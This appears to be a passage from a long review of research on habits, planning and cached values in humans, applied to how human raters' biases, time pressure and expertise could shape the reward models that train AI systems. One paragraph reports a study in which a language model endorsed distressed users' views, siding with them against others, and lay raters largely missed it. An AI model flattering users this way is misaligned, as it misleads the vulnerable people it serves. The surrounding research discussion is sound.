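Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* that even after a fully successful devaluation, people may persist because the habit is strong or because their goal-directed control is weak. People with strong habits may also pass the test because they have time to overrule them, which is why some newer tests limit the time to respond. The other standard test for habits, contingency degradation, changes the link between action and reward so that responding now prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report their result in their title, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction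 in humans*.

### The two-step task

The two-step task doesn't need a separate devaluation stage, because the chances of reward change constantly. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 people play 201 rounds each. A player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a blue screen 70 per cent of the time and a pink screen 30 per cent of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols. The player picks one and either wins money or gets nothing. Each of these four symbols has its own chance of winning, which drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, while the 70/30 split stays fixed. Players knew beforehand that each first symbol led mainly to one screen, but had to find out which.

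Suppose a player chooses A, lands on the pink screen against the odds, and wins. Let every value start at 0.5, let a win count as 1, and let the learning rate be 0.2. A player who learns a cached value for A directly from the win raises it to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. B stays at 0.5, so this player chooses A again. A planner instead raises the value of the winning pink symbol to 0.6 and works out how likely each first choice is to lead there:

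Planned value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

Planned value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner switches to B, because B is the better route to the pink screen. The full set of predictions is:

| Last round | Cached-value learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | repeat the first choice | repeat |
| Rare transition, win | repeat | switch |
| Common transition, no win | switch | switch |
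| Rare transition, no win | switch | repeat |

Daw and colleagues found signs of both planning and habit. On average, players were more likely to repeat a first choice after a win, whichever transition had preceded it, but the effect of winning also depended on the type of transition. Of the 17 players, 14 showed the cached-value pattern, 10 showed the planning pattern, and 7 showed both.

The researchers then fitted a model in which players choose by a weighted average of the two values:

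Q(a) = w × planned value + (1 − w) × cached value

The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the players had weights between 0.29 and 0.59. The weight applies to the values in every round, so a median of 0.39 doesn't mean that people planned in 39 per cent of rounds. In the example above, a player with a weight of 0.39 gives A a score of 0.57 and B a score of 0.53, and so leans towards A. Only a player with a weight above about 0.71 would lean towards B.

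### Cached values or muddled planning

The size of w depends heavily on how the experimenter explains the game. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that more detailed instructions led people to make mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. The instructions used a story about travelling by magic carpet or spaceship to explain the rare transitions. A conference poster with early figures, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), reported a median w of 0.76 for one story and 0.79 for the other, with 45 participants in all. In an earlier experiment with 206 people and abstract instructions, the median was 0.27.

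Feher da Silva and Hare suggest that people given abstract instructions often plan, but with a wrong model of the game, and that researchers mistake the result for model-free learning. They simulated a planner that learned faster from rounds with a common transition (a learning rate of 0.8) than from rounds with a rare one (0.2), as a person might if they thought the rare rounds were flukes. A win after a common transition makes this planner much more likely to repeat its first choice, while a win after a rare transition makes it only slightly more likely to switch. On average across the two, winning makes it more likely to repeat its first choice, the pattern researchers attribute to cached values.

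Model-free learners can also be mistaken for planners. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), the same two researchers show that fairly small changes to the task's design can make purely model-free learners produce the planning pattern.

Muddled planning probably doesn't fully explain these results, though. When another team gave the magic carpet instructions to 59 people, they again found a mixture, even after excluding those who failed a question about the rules. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, tried to explain their participants' choices with three kinds of planner that held false beliefs about the game. All three fitted the data worse than the standard models did. People may hold false beliefs other than the three the researchers tried.

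In the same experiment, Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues gave 67 healthy volunteers a simpler version of the game, with an 80/20 split, and told them nothing about its structure. In the first 300 rounds, people repeated choices that had won and showed no reliable sign of planning. By the third session of 300 rounds, only 10 of the 67 were detectably using a model. After the researchers explained the structure to some participants, planning increased strongly.

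Yet the volunteers had learned part of the structure early on. In the first session they took about 400 milliseconds to press the second key after a common transition and 514 after a rare one, so they already expected the common screen, although their choices didn't reflect it. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) reached a similar conclusion from people's mouse movements. A person with a low w may therefore have a mental model but not use it to choose.

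### Habits without values

A more basic objection is that model-free learning may be the wrong account of habit. In *Habits without values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig propose that habits grow because taking an action directly strengthens the tendency to take it again. A simple rule of this kind, for the action a person has just taken, is

H ← H + α(1 − H)

where H is the strength of the habit in that situation and α is again a learning rate. The strength of the alternatives shrinks towards zero. Unlike the rule for cached values, this one contains no reward. If α = 0.1 and H starts at 0, ten repetitions bring it to 0.65 and thirty bring it to 0.96, whether the results were good, bad or unknown.

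Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace the idea that habits come from repetition, with or without reward, to writers such as William James. *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2019) explains that learning an outcome's new value should be enough to change a habit that depends on value, whereas a habit built by repetition would survive. The original paper supports the idea with computer simulations, which show that a rule without values can produce habits, but not that people's habits work this way.

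Data from the two-step task are consistent with such habits. Daw and colleagues found that people tended to repeat their first choice whether or not it had been rewarded, and their model has a separate parameter for this tendency. A habit without values would affect that parameter and not w. A person could therefore have a w close to 1, which looks like almost pure planning, and still strongly tend to repeat their last choice. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also reports that goals influenced choices less as people repeated their actions.

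In the phone app study, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour after devaluation. If model-free learning and habit were the same thing, model-free learners should instead have kept responding for devalued outcomes. Model-based learning was related to neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour. These results come from a single exploratory analysis, but they fit with the finding of Nebe and colleagues that different laboratory measures of habit don't agree with one another. The evidence doesn't support calling a group of people "habitual" based on w alone.

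### What a mixture weight says about a rater

If raters did have a stable weight on looking ahead, its size could determine which of the two code changes a reward model learns to prefer. In the earlier example, cached values favour the catch-all handler by 0.8 and looking ahead favours stopping with an error by 0.75. A rater with a weight of 0.39 would see a gap of 0.61 × 0.8 − 0.39 × 0.75 ≈ 0.20 in favour of the catch-all handler and, under the logistic rule, would choose it about 55 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on such raters would learn a slight preference for the worse change. With a weight above about 0.52, the preference would reverse.

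But we can't assume that the laboratory weight of 0.39 applies to raters. Median weights have ranged from 0.27 to 0.79 in nearly the same game, depending largely on the instructions. The weight also changes with incentives, and Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) report in *When models matter* that the demands of the environment guide how much people rely on planning. The weight is also hard to measure in one person. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019) tried to make the estimates more reliable by using reaction times as well as choices. So it would be hard to justify selecting raters by their score on a two-step task.

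Estimating w also requires outcome feedback, which rating work usually lacks. Researchers calculate w from how a win or loss in one round changes the choice in the next, and players see each result within seconds and keep part of the money. A rater who never learns whether the approved code worked produces no such sequence of outcomes and choices. The rater may still rely on cached values, perhaps formed over years of programming, but the two-step analysis couldn't detect them.

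Knowing how actions lead to outcomes seems likely to matter for rating too. Nobody can plan through a program whose purpose they don't know, and the volunteers in Lisbon and New York rarely worked out even a very simple structure from experience. Telling raters what the code is for and what depends on it would be the equivalent of explaining the task to the volunteers. Experiments on rating would need to test whether this changes ratings as much as an explanation changes people's own choices.

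One experiment, reported in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022), does connect the two-step task with ratings. People played a version of the task and also rated shapes that had no bearing on the rewards. Model-based prediction errors, calculated after the outcome, best explained the changes in their ratings. This is relevant to the idea that planning helps to train the cache, which Crockett applied to moral judgement. Daw and colleagues had raised the same possibility after finding that a brain signal usually linked to model-free learning also reflected planned values. If planning does help to train the cache, a rating that a person retrieves instantly, without looking ahead, can still reflect their earlier planning. However, the participants were rating shapes they had chosen themselves while playing for rewards, which is quite different from scoring the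 work of an AI system.

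## Experiments on time pressure, mental load and stress

Looking ahead takes time and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. People who are rushed, distracted or stressed might therefore rely more on habits and cached values. Experiments support this fairly well for time pressure, although most of them test trained key presses and provide little evidence about cached values. Experiments on mental load provide some support. Early experiments also found an effect of stress, but later ones often have not.

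### Old responses under time pressure

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) taught people which of four keys to press for each of four signals. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that one group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, while the other practised only until they knew the keys, which took about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the signals. When people had little time to respond, those with long practice pressed the old key more often than those with short practice. When people had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

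The experimenters controlled how long people had to prepare by playing four evenly spaced tones and asking them to respond on the last one. The later the signal appeared, the less time people had. Hardwick and colleagues suggest that the habit was active even when people had plenty of time, but that they could then prepare the correct response before they had to press. De Wit and colleagues may have found no effect of extra training because their participants had time to overrule their habits.

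Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe two experiments that support the same conclusion. In one, heavily trained people could follow the new rule but needed more time. In the other, people slowed down more when they responded correctly to a devalued outcome than to one they still wanted. This slowing grew with training, and the experimenters could detect it only under time pressure. However, slowing down and pressing the old key by mistake may not reflect the same habit. Rafei and colleagues cite a comparison in which the people who slowed most were not the ones who made the most old-key errors.

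People could press the old key out of habit, without consulting a cached value. These experiments therefore show that haste can trigger a habit, but not whether it also makes people consult cached values instead of thinking ahead.

### A habitual sequence against a known reward

*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can restrain a habit when they have very little time. Sixty people watched four boxes on a screen and had 600 milliseconds to press the matching key whenever a target appeared in one of them. They did 14 blocks of 480 trials over two days. In every other block, the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions, which the experimenters didn't mention. People responded about 10 milliseconds faster and made slightly fewer errors in these blocks, so they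 had picked up the sequence.

In 15 per cent of trials, people could choose between two targets. One box gave a point 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and people knew beforehand which boxes were better. In the repeating blocks, one target was always the next step in the sequence, and it could be the better or the worse box.

People chose the better box in about 85 per cent of these trials. Compared with blocks with no sequence, they chose it more often when the sequence led to it and less often when the sequence led to the worse box. Those who had gained the most speed from the sequence also tended to show the largest difference (a correlation of 0.65).

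Wagner and colleagues measured the strength of a habit by counting. Suppose that a person has pressed a certain pair of keys 50 times, and has followed it with the third key 45 times. The habit strength R of the third key after that pair is then 45/50 = 0.9. In the simplest version of their model, the choice depends on

log-odds of choosing the better box = θ_Q × ΔQ + θ_R × ΔR

where ΔQ is the difference in learned value between the two boxes, ΔR is the difference in habit strength, and the two θs are the weights that the person gives them. R contains no rewards, so this is a habit without values of the kind that Miller and colleagues proposed. Models with R in them predicted choices better than models that used learned values alone.

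A more elaborate version lets a person give the habit less weight when it conflicts with the goal. The data clearly favoured this version over the simplest one for 30 of the 60 people, clearly favoured the simplest one for 7, and were inconclusive for the other 23. So at least some people seem able to hold back a habit within 600 milliseconds, and to do so only when it conflicts with the goal.

Every trial had the same deadline, so the experiment can't show how much the deadline contributed to the errors. Wagner and colleagues call one part of the model goal-directed, but it learns Q from past rewards by the same rule as a cached value. Each key press led straight to its result, so there was nothing to plan. The habit was therefore competing with a value that people could have learned or remembered without any foresight.

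In an earlier version of the task with 100 people, Frölich and colleagues quickened the pace for half of the participants late in the experiment by cutting the feedback after each trial from 400 to 250 milliseconds. They kept the 600-millisecond deadline, so participants had as much time to respond as before. The faster pace had no significant effect.

### Two tests of habit with the same time limits

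Rafei and colleagues asked whether time pressure would also reveal habits in an outcome devaluation test. They gave two groups the same training of 1,440 trials over six days. In each trial, people helped a character contact one of four organisations by telephone or bicycle. The right choice earned points and a picture of a landscape or a face, depending on the organisation.

The 29 people in the devaluation group then learned that the character was bored with either nature or company, and that they should stop responding to the two organisations that led to it. The 28 people in the remapping group learned that two of the organisations now wanted the other form of contact. Both groups had to respond when a tone sounded, between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds after the organisation appeared.

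The remapping group behaved as Hardwick's participants had. With less than half a second to prepare, they were right on 64 per cent of trials where the rule had changed, compared with 89 per cent where it hadn't. The share of old responses fell by about 19 percentage points when people had 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, and by about 28 points with more than 1.1 seconds.

In the devaluation group, people pressed for the unwanted outcome slightly more often when they had more time. Much of this increase came from two people who seemed to be doing the opposite of what the instructions asked. But there was another complication, which was that people in a hurry tended not to press at all. With less than half a second, they failed to respond on about 21 per cent of trials even when they still wanted the outcome. Rafei and colleagues corrected for this with an index:

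Habit index = 1 − [P(press | outcome still wanted) − P(press | outcome devalued)]

In the shortest time window, people pressed on about 78 per cent of trials with a wanted outcome and 17 per cent of trials with a devalued one, so the index was about 0.38. In the longest window it was about 0.32. A similar index for the remapping group fell from about 0.50 to about 0.10. More time therefore reduced habitual responding in both groups, but far more in the remapping test.

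One likely reason is that people can pass a devaluation test by doing nothing, which is also what many of them do when they run out of time. Another is that people forgot what their actions led to. Before the test, they matched organisations to outcomes correctly 79 per cent of the time, down from 93 per cent on the first day, and those who remembered less tended to have a higher habit index. The experimenters then corrected participants' mistakes, but participants may have forgotten again by the time they were tested. Someone who presses because they misremember the outcome is still pursuing a goal, so extra time wouldn't help them.

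The experiment had no group with little training, so some errors at the shortest times may be mistakes that people without the habit would also make with a fifth of a second to prepare. The length and source of the training could matter too. Rafei and colleagues describe a study by Du and Haith in which extra training made it harder to withhold a response only when the experimenters used associations people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. A few days of practice may be a poor guide to habits that a programmer has built up over years.

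### A second task to do at the same time

Adding mental load tests more directly whether planning needs working memory. In *The Curse of Planning* (Otto et al., 2013), people played the two-step task while doing another demanding task. The added load made their choices more model-free, as we would expect if planning draws on a limited resource that looking up a cached value does not need.

Muddled planning could also explain this result, as it could other results from the two-step task. Distracted people might lose track of which screen they had reached, or how they got there, and so plan badly. Distraction makes their foresight less useful under both explanations, but cached values replace it only under the habitual one.

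The effect may also wear off with practice. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, researchers trained people on the two-step task for three consecutive days. One group of 22 did a second task during parts of every day, and another group of 23 did it only on the third. With training, planning came to depend less on spare mental capacity. Practice can therefore make planning more automatic as well as build habits, and a rater who has traced the consequences of hundreds of similar code changes might be able to do so even when distracted.

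### Early findings on stress

Stress might work the same way, by using up the resources that planning needs. Schwabe and Wolf (2009, 2010) reported that people under acute stress kept performing actions whose outcomes they no longer wanted, whether the stress came before the learning stage or after the outcome had been devalued. But Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025) point out in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* that the effect appeared only in the first trials of the test, before people had noticed that the actions no longer produced anything.

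Attempts to repeat the finding have not succeeded. Zwosta and colleagues cite one that used a stronger form of devaluation and found no effect of stress. Two others copied the original procedure exactly and found no difference between stressed and unstressed people. But in those two, even the unstressed people failed to adjust to the devaluation, so there was no goal-directed behaviour for stress to disrupt.

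In a separate 2013 experiment, Otto, Raio and colleagues had some people hold a hand in ice water for three minutes and others in water at room temperature. Everyone then played 200 rounds of the two-step task, with 1.5 seconds for each choice. The researchers reported that stress reduced planning but left model-free learning intact. High working-memory capacity seemed to protect people, since those who released more of the stress hormone cortisol planned less only if their capacity was low.

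Raio, Konova and Otto (2020) later looked at other features of the same data in *Trait impulsivity and acute stress interact to influence choice and decision speed*. Stressed people, especially impulsive ones, were more likely to repeat their second choice in a round, whether or not it had won. The effect of a win on the next first choice, which is the usual sign of a cached value, was no stronger under stress. This looks more like a habit of repetition than greater use of cached values.

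Park, Lee and Chey (2017) reported different results again in *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome*. They analysed data from 52 students, half of whom had held a hand in ice water while a stranger filmed them. The students then played 240 rounds of a two-step task in which the best first choice kept changing. Stressed students earned less and chose the better option less often. They also took in new information more slowly, with a median learning rate of 0.27 against 0.53 in the control group.

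Park and colleagues fitted a model with separate terms for planning and model-free learning after rewarded and unrewarded rounds. Only the model-free term for unrewarded rounds differed reliably between stressed and unstressed students. Unstressed students tended to stick with their first choice after winning nothing, and this tendency almost disappeared under stress. Park and colleagues concluded that stress strengthens model-free learning from bad outcomes and doesn't weaken planning.

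A simpler analysis in the same paper suggests that stress may instead have reduced planning, as Otto, Raio and colleagues had found. Stress didn't reliably change the overall effect of a win on the next choice, but it did change how much that effect depended on the type of transition, and this dependence is the usual sign of planning. The conclusion therefore depends on which analysis we trust.

### No shift towards habit in 129 people

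Zwosta and colleagues put about half of 129 people under stress across two experiments. In the first, the stressed group gave a mock job interview and did mental arithmetic in front of a two-person jury. In the second, the stressed group did arithmetic on camera with a foot in ice-cold water. The control groups did similar but undemanding tasks. Cortisol rose sharply and mood worsened in the stressed groups, which showed that the procedures had induced stress.

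Before the stress, all participants learned to produce a blue or an orange background with two keys. The key for each colour depended on whether the picture on the screen showed something natural or artificial. After the stress, they completed 784 trials of habit training, 98 for each of eight pictures. For each picture, one key either earned money or avoided a loss.

In the test, people no longer earned money and had to produce a colour the experimenters named. The trained key was correct for some pictures and wrong for others. People made more errors and responded more slowly when it was wrong, so the training had created habits. But stress didn't increase this interference or affect how often people pressed the trained key when they could choose freely.

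A result like this means little if the experiment was too small to detect an effect. Zwosta and colleagues calculated their experiment's statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if there is one. For a medium effect of stress on habit (about 6 per cent of the relevant variation in scores), the power was above 99 per cent. For a small effect (about 1 per cent), it was 89 per cent for errors and above 99 per cent for response times. They made this calculation after collecting the data, but it isn't circular because they used conventional effect sizes rather than the one they had observed.

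They also compared the two hypotheses directly and found the data about five times as likely if stress had no effect on interference as if it had one, given a standard assumption about how large such effects tend to be. This moderate evidence against an effect, together with the power calculation, makes a general shift towards habit after a short stressor unlikely, at least in people like these and for habits of this kind. The habits were fairly weak. In free choices, people pressed the right-hand key 70 per cent of the time if they had trained with it and 64 per cent if they had trained with the left. Stress might have a larger effect when habits are stronger.

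### Who might be vulnerable to stress

Researchers have tried to reconcile these findings by proposing that stress affects only some people. The main candidates are people who have a large cortisol response, a lot of stress in their lives already, or low working-memory capacity.

Zwosta and colleagues could check two of these. They repeated the analysis with only the stressed people whose cortisol rose substantially and the unstressed people whose cortisol did not, and again found no effect. The size of the cortisol response barely correlated with any of their three measures of habit. With 128 people, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, so a weaker link remains possible. Questionnaires about long-term stress didn't predict habits either.

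The study didn't measure working memory, so that explanation remains open. It also excluded 22 people who made too many errors in training or in the part of the test that didn't involve habits, and included only healthy non-smokers aged 18 to 30. If stress mainly affects people who are already struggling with a task, these choices could have excluded some of the people it affects.

Friedel, Sebold and colleagues (2017), in *How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact*, measured stress over the previous year by asking 95 healthy adults which of 43 events, from a minor offence to the death of a spouse, had happened to them. Stress on its own didn't predict how people played the two-step task. Among people who did poorly on a test of mental speed, those who had had more stressful years planned less and were more model-free. Faster people showed the reverse pattern.

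The evidence for this is thin. The results were only just significant, and they were not significant when the researchers divided people into two groups by level of stress. Their test of working memory showed no such interaction, which counts somewhat against the idea that working memory offers general protection. The researchers also did not assign people to a stressful year, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern.

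### From laboratory deadlines to rating work

Raters take longer to respond. The contractors who compared short clips for Christiano and colleagues took several seconds over each pair, and a person reviewing a code change may take minutes. Even a few seconds is ample time to replace a habitual key press with a different one.

But 600 milliseconds was enough time in the laboratory because people only had to recall which key was now correct. A rater might need several minutes to trace what the program will do with a wrong value and see that a catch-all handler could corrupt important records. A thirty-second limit might therefore restrict foresight more than a 600-millisecond limit did in the key-pressing task. A time limit probably matters when it is shorter than the time needed to think the case through. Raters might then fall back on a habit, a cached value or a shallower attempt to look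 ahead, and we can't tell which from key-press experiments.

The remapping results suggest a risk when guidelines change. Suppose raters have long approved of code with catch-all exception handlers, and a developer tells them to prefer code that lets errors show. They may accept the new rule but still pick the old answer when hurried. Unlike random mistakes, these would all favour the handler.

In the earlier example, raters who look ahead choose the handler about 32 per cent of the time. If they also picked it automatically in a tenth of comparisons, their overall rate would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.32, or about 39 per cent. The reward model would then learn a gap of about 0.45 in favour of stopping with an error, instead of 0.75. If they picked the handler automatically in more than about 26 per cent of comparisons, the reward model would score it higher than stopping with an error. In the remapping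 group, old responses had fallen to roughly a tenth of trials once people had about a second to respond, so slips of the hand alone are unlikely to reach 26 per cent at the pace of most rating. Slips of judgement might be that frequent, but these experiments did not test complicated judgements.

The finding on mental load probably carries over better, because people still need working memory when they have more time. A rater who has to keep a long list of criteria in mind while reading an unfamiliar program has less capacity left to work out what the program will do. This is still an extrapolation from experiments in which people chose for themselves and saw the result of every choice.

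There is no good basis for assuming that raters under stress judge by habit. But developers also cannot conclude from Zwosta's experiments that quotas are harmless, since a fifteen-minute stressor is very different from months of working to a target. None of these experiments varied fatigue. A direct test of fatigue would give raters the same outputs early and late in a shift, including cases like the two code changes, where foresight and past experience favour different answers.

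## Studies of expertise: deeper planning and better intuition

An expert might judge better than a novice by looking further ahead, by having more accurate cached values, or both. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, ask whether expertise comes mostly from look-ahead search or from pattern recognition. In chess, pattern recognition means that a familiar group of pieces brings to mind a typical move and a rough valuation, much like a cached value. Search and pattern recognition are hard to separate. Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, describe a theory in which a player imagines a move, recognises patterns in the resulting position, and repeats the process from there.

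Estimates of how far chess players look ahead vary widely. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classic studies that put the average for top players between 3.6 and 5.4 moves, and another that put it at 13.8 for grandmasters. How far people plan depends a lot on the problem. In the paper's own experiment, 65 people solved puzzles that involved planning a route through one to eight targets, and they tended to plan only as far as each puzzle required. An early chess study found no difference in depth between strong and weaker players, which Campitelli and colleagues attribute to its use of a single, fairly simple position.

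### Inferring planning depth from moves

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so nobody can plan it out completely.

The researchers inferred planning depth by fitting a computer model to each player's moves. The model gives a position a quick score based on a weighted count of board features. It then searches through possible replies, and replies to those, extending the line of play that looks best so far and dropping moves that look poor. It also omits features at random to simulate lapses of attention.

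Suppose the quick scores for two moves are 2.3 and 1.8. A player who looks no further picks the first. But if the opponent's best reply would lower the first move's score to 0.3, and no reply would lower the second's much, a player who considers replies picks the second. One such choice is weak evidence of how far a player plans, but over many moves, some sizes of search tree fit the player's choices better than others. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play in the best-fitting tree. In one experiment, the fitted model predicted 41 per cent of moves exactly, far more than chance. It also predicted, less precisely, how long people took and where they looked.

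Thirty people then played over five sessions and gained an average of 90 Elo points, enough to win about 63 per cent of games against their earlier selves. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. The players' quick scores became slightly less accurate, which lowered their ratings by about 7 points. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning also deepened over the first 100 games and oversights became rarer, but the quick scores improved too. They had more room to improve because they started out less accurate than those of the laboratory players.

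These results support deeper planning more clearly than better cached values. But the quick score is only roughly a cached value, since a player can work out from the rules that three in a row is promising without ever having won that way. A hundred games is also very little practice compared with a programmer's career. The depths, typically four to six moves, are probably too high because the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, but depth still increased with practice when the researchers changed the stopping rule.

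More experienced players were also better at reconstructing from memory the features that matter in the game. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that better pattern recognition lets players evaluate more positions in the same time, and so plan deeper. If so, pattern recognition and planning depth would improve together.

### Knowing when to think

Looking ahead is worth the effort only when it might change the decision. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, measured this in about 12.5 million games. For each position they used a chess program to find the best move after a very shallow search and after a deep one, and then calculated

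benefit of thinking = U(move after deep search) − U(move after shallow search)

where U is the probability of winning after the move, as judged by the deep search. In one position, the shallow search recommends taking a pawn with the queen. The deep search finds that this leaves the king open to checkmate and that offering to exchange queens avoids it, so the benefit is large. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero.

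Players thought longer about positions where the benefit was larger. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time increased by about 0.67 seconds in games where each player had one minute in total, and by about 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The link was stronger among better players at every time setting, though Russek and colleagues call the difference modest.

Players can't know the benefit of thinking before they have done it. A measure of how uncertain the choice looked beforehand explained their thinking time better than the actual benefit did. They thought for longer if several moves looked plausible, even when a deep search would not have changed the move.

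Part of expertise may therefore be a sense of when a quick judgement isn't enough. An expert code reviewer might pass a catch-all error handler in a throwaway script but stop to think about one that affects important records. The chess data don't show that raters do this, and raters can have different incentives. Chess players win more games if they think at the right moments, but a rater who earns a fixed amount per comparison has a reason to hurry through all of them.

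### Novices who look ahead a little

People new to a task have few cached values for it, but their judgements are not random. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 238 people read the rules of unfamiliar board games and estimated, without playing, the chances of a draw and of a first-player win in each game. The 121 games varied the board and rules of noughts and crosses.

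A model of shallow simulation matched people's answers well. At each turn, it scores each possible move by how far the move advances the player's own line and how far it blocks the opponent's, without looking further ahead. It then picks a move with some randomness. It plays about six imaginary games this way and counts the results. The model explained 81 per cent of the variation in people's average estimates, close to the maximum of about 82 per cent that any model could explain given how consistent people's judgements were. A model that searched about five moves deep explained 65 per cent, and one that moved at random explained 47 per cent.

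The shallow model also generally best predicted the moves of 302 first-time players. Another 314 people watched recordings of these games, which stopped partway through, and said where the player should move next. The shallow model usually fitted their answers best too. This task is closer to rating than those in most of the psychology studies, because people were thinking about someone else's move, although they were not scoring a move already made.

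Collins and colleagues chose games similar to noughts and crosses, so experience of that game may have helped. The model did worse on some games in which completing a line lost the game instead of winning it. Still, the results suggest that novices can make model-based judgements without planning far ahead.

Shallow foresight can affect a reward model in the same way as a misleading cached value. A novice who imagines only the next step of a program sees that the catch-all exception handler prevents a crash, but not that it leads to corrupted records later. The novice therefore prefers the handler, as would a rater with a high cached value for it.

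### When to trust intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied its successes. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that professionals' quick judgements deserve trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback.

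Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions fairly well. Some can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, because early signs exist and the nurses have seen many sick babies. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since the price already reflects any public information that would help.

Programming often meets the first condition, because a given fault tends to cause the same kinds of trouble, but rating often fails the second, because a rater may never learn whether an approved change worked. Even experienced programmers who get feedback can learn the wrong lesson if some failures stay hidden. In the worked example, the handler causes serious harm in 30 per cent of cases. Suppose a programmer learns of only a third of those failures and counts the rest as successes. The handler then appears to bring +0.5 in 90 per cent of cases and −4 in 10 per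 cent, an average of +0.05, when its true average is −0.85. The programmer's cached value will settle near +0.05, above the −0.1 for stopping with an error, and more experience of this sort won't correct the preference.

Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case of misleading feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor seemed good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

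Confidence is not a reliable sign that an intuition is sound. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he still felt sure about each new candidate. Skill can also vary between tasks within one profession. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. A rater's good record on one kind of output is therefore weak evidence that they can judge another.

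People with good intuition still need to look ahead. Klein found that fire commanders usually thought of a single plan from experience, then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. A rater receives the plan from the AI system, so imagining how it would turn out probably matters more.

An old study of clinicians suggests that a reward model might be more consistent than its raters. A researcher had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests and built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same rule every time. A reward model could likewise average out raters' random errors, but it would keep any mistake they made consistently.

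### Expert and non-expert raters

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, study raters who know different amounts about different parts of a task. They multiply the scores in the logistic rule by a reliability term, β, which depends on both the rater and the pair of clips. At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and a higher β makes the rater more likely to pick the clip with the higher reward. With four simulated raters, a walking robot earned an average reward of 259 when the software chose a rater at random for each comparison, and 890 when it chose the most reliable one. On a pole-balancing task, the averages were 396 and 756, but results varied widely between the five runs. The software was given the raters' β values, which a developer would have to estimate.

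In this model, a lack of expertise only adds noise. In the code example, where looking ahead favours stopping with an error by 0.75, a rater with β = 0.2 would still choose that option about 54 per cent of the time. Raters who relied on their caches chose the handler 69 per cent of the time, which no positive β can produce in this model. Collecting more ratings averages out noise, but not a bias that most raters share.

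Studies of real raters suggest that non-experts have both problems. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared how two annotators from a professional counselling programme and 94 members of the public judged a language model's replies to people in distress. In 30 cases, both trained annotators agreed that the reply endorsed the person's view of events, for example by siding with them against someone else. A majority of the lay raters noticed this in only 18 of those cases. Lay raters also agreed poorly with one another.

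The model endorsed more when told to answer as a friend than as a therapist, but lay raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Training a reward model on those helpfulness scores would do little to discourage endorsement. It is less clear whether a reward model should discourage it, because endorsement can be appropriate, the trained annotators agreed only moderately about when it occurred, and Chi and colleagues didn't measure how the replies affected people.

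Another comparison, in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), supports the same conclusion. In 48 per cent of the conversations where experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way.

Experts and the public can have opposite preferences in creative writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had people compare short passages by trained writers and AI systems, all imitating well-known authors. When the systems worked from a prompt, the 28 expert judges preferred the human passage 82.7 per cent of the time. After the systems were trained further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62 per cent of the time. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing in both cases. They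 mostly cited how easy a passage was to read, while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

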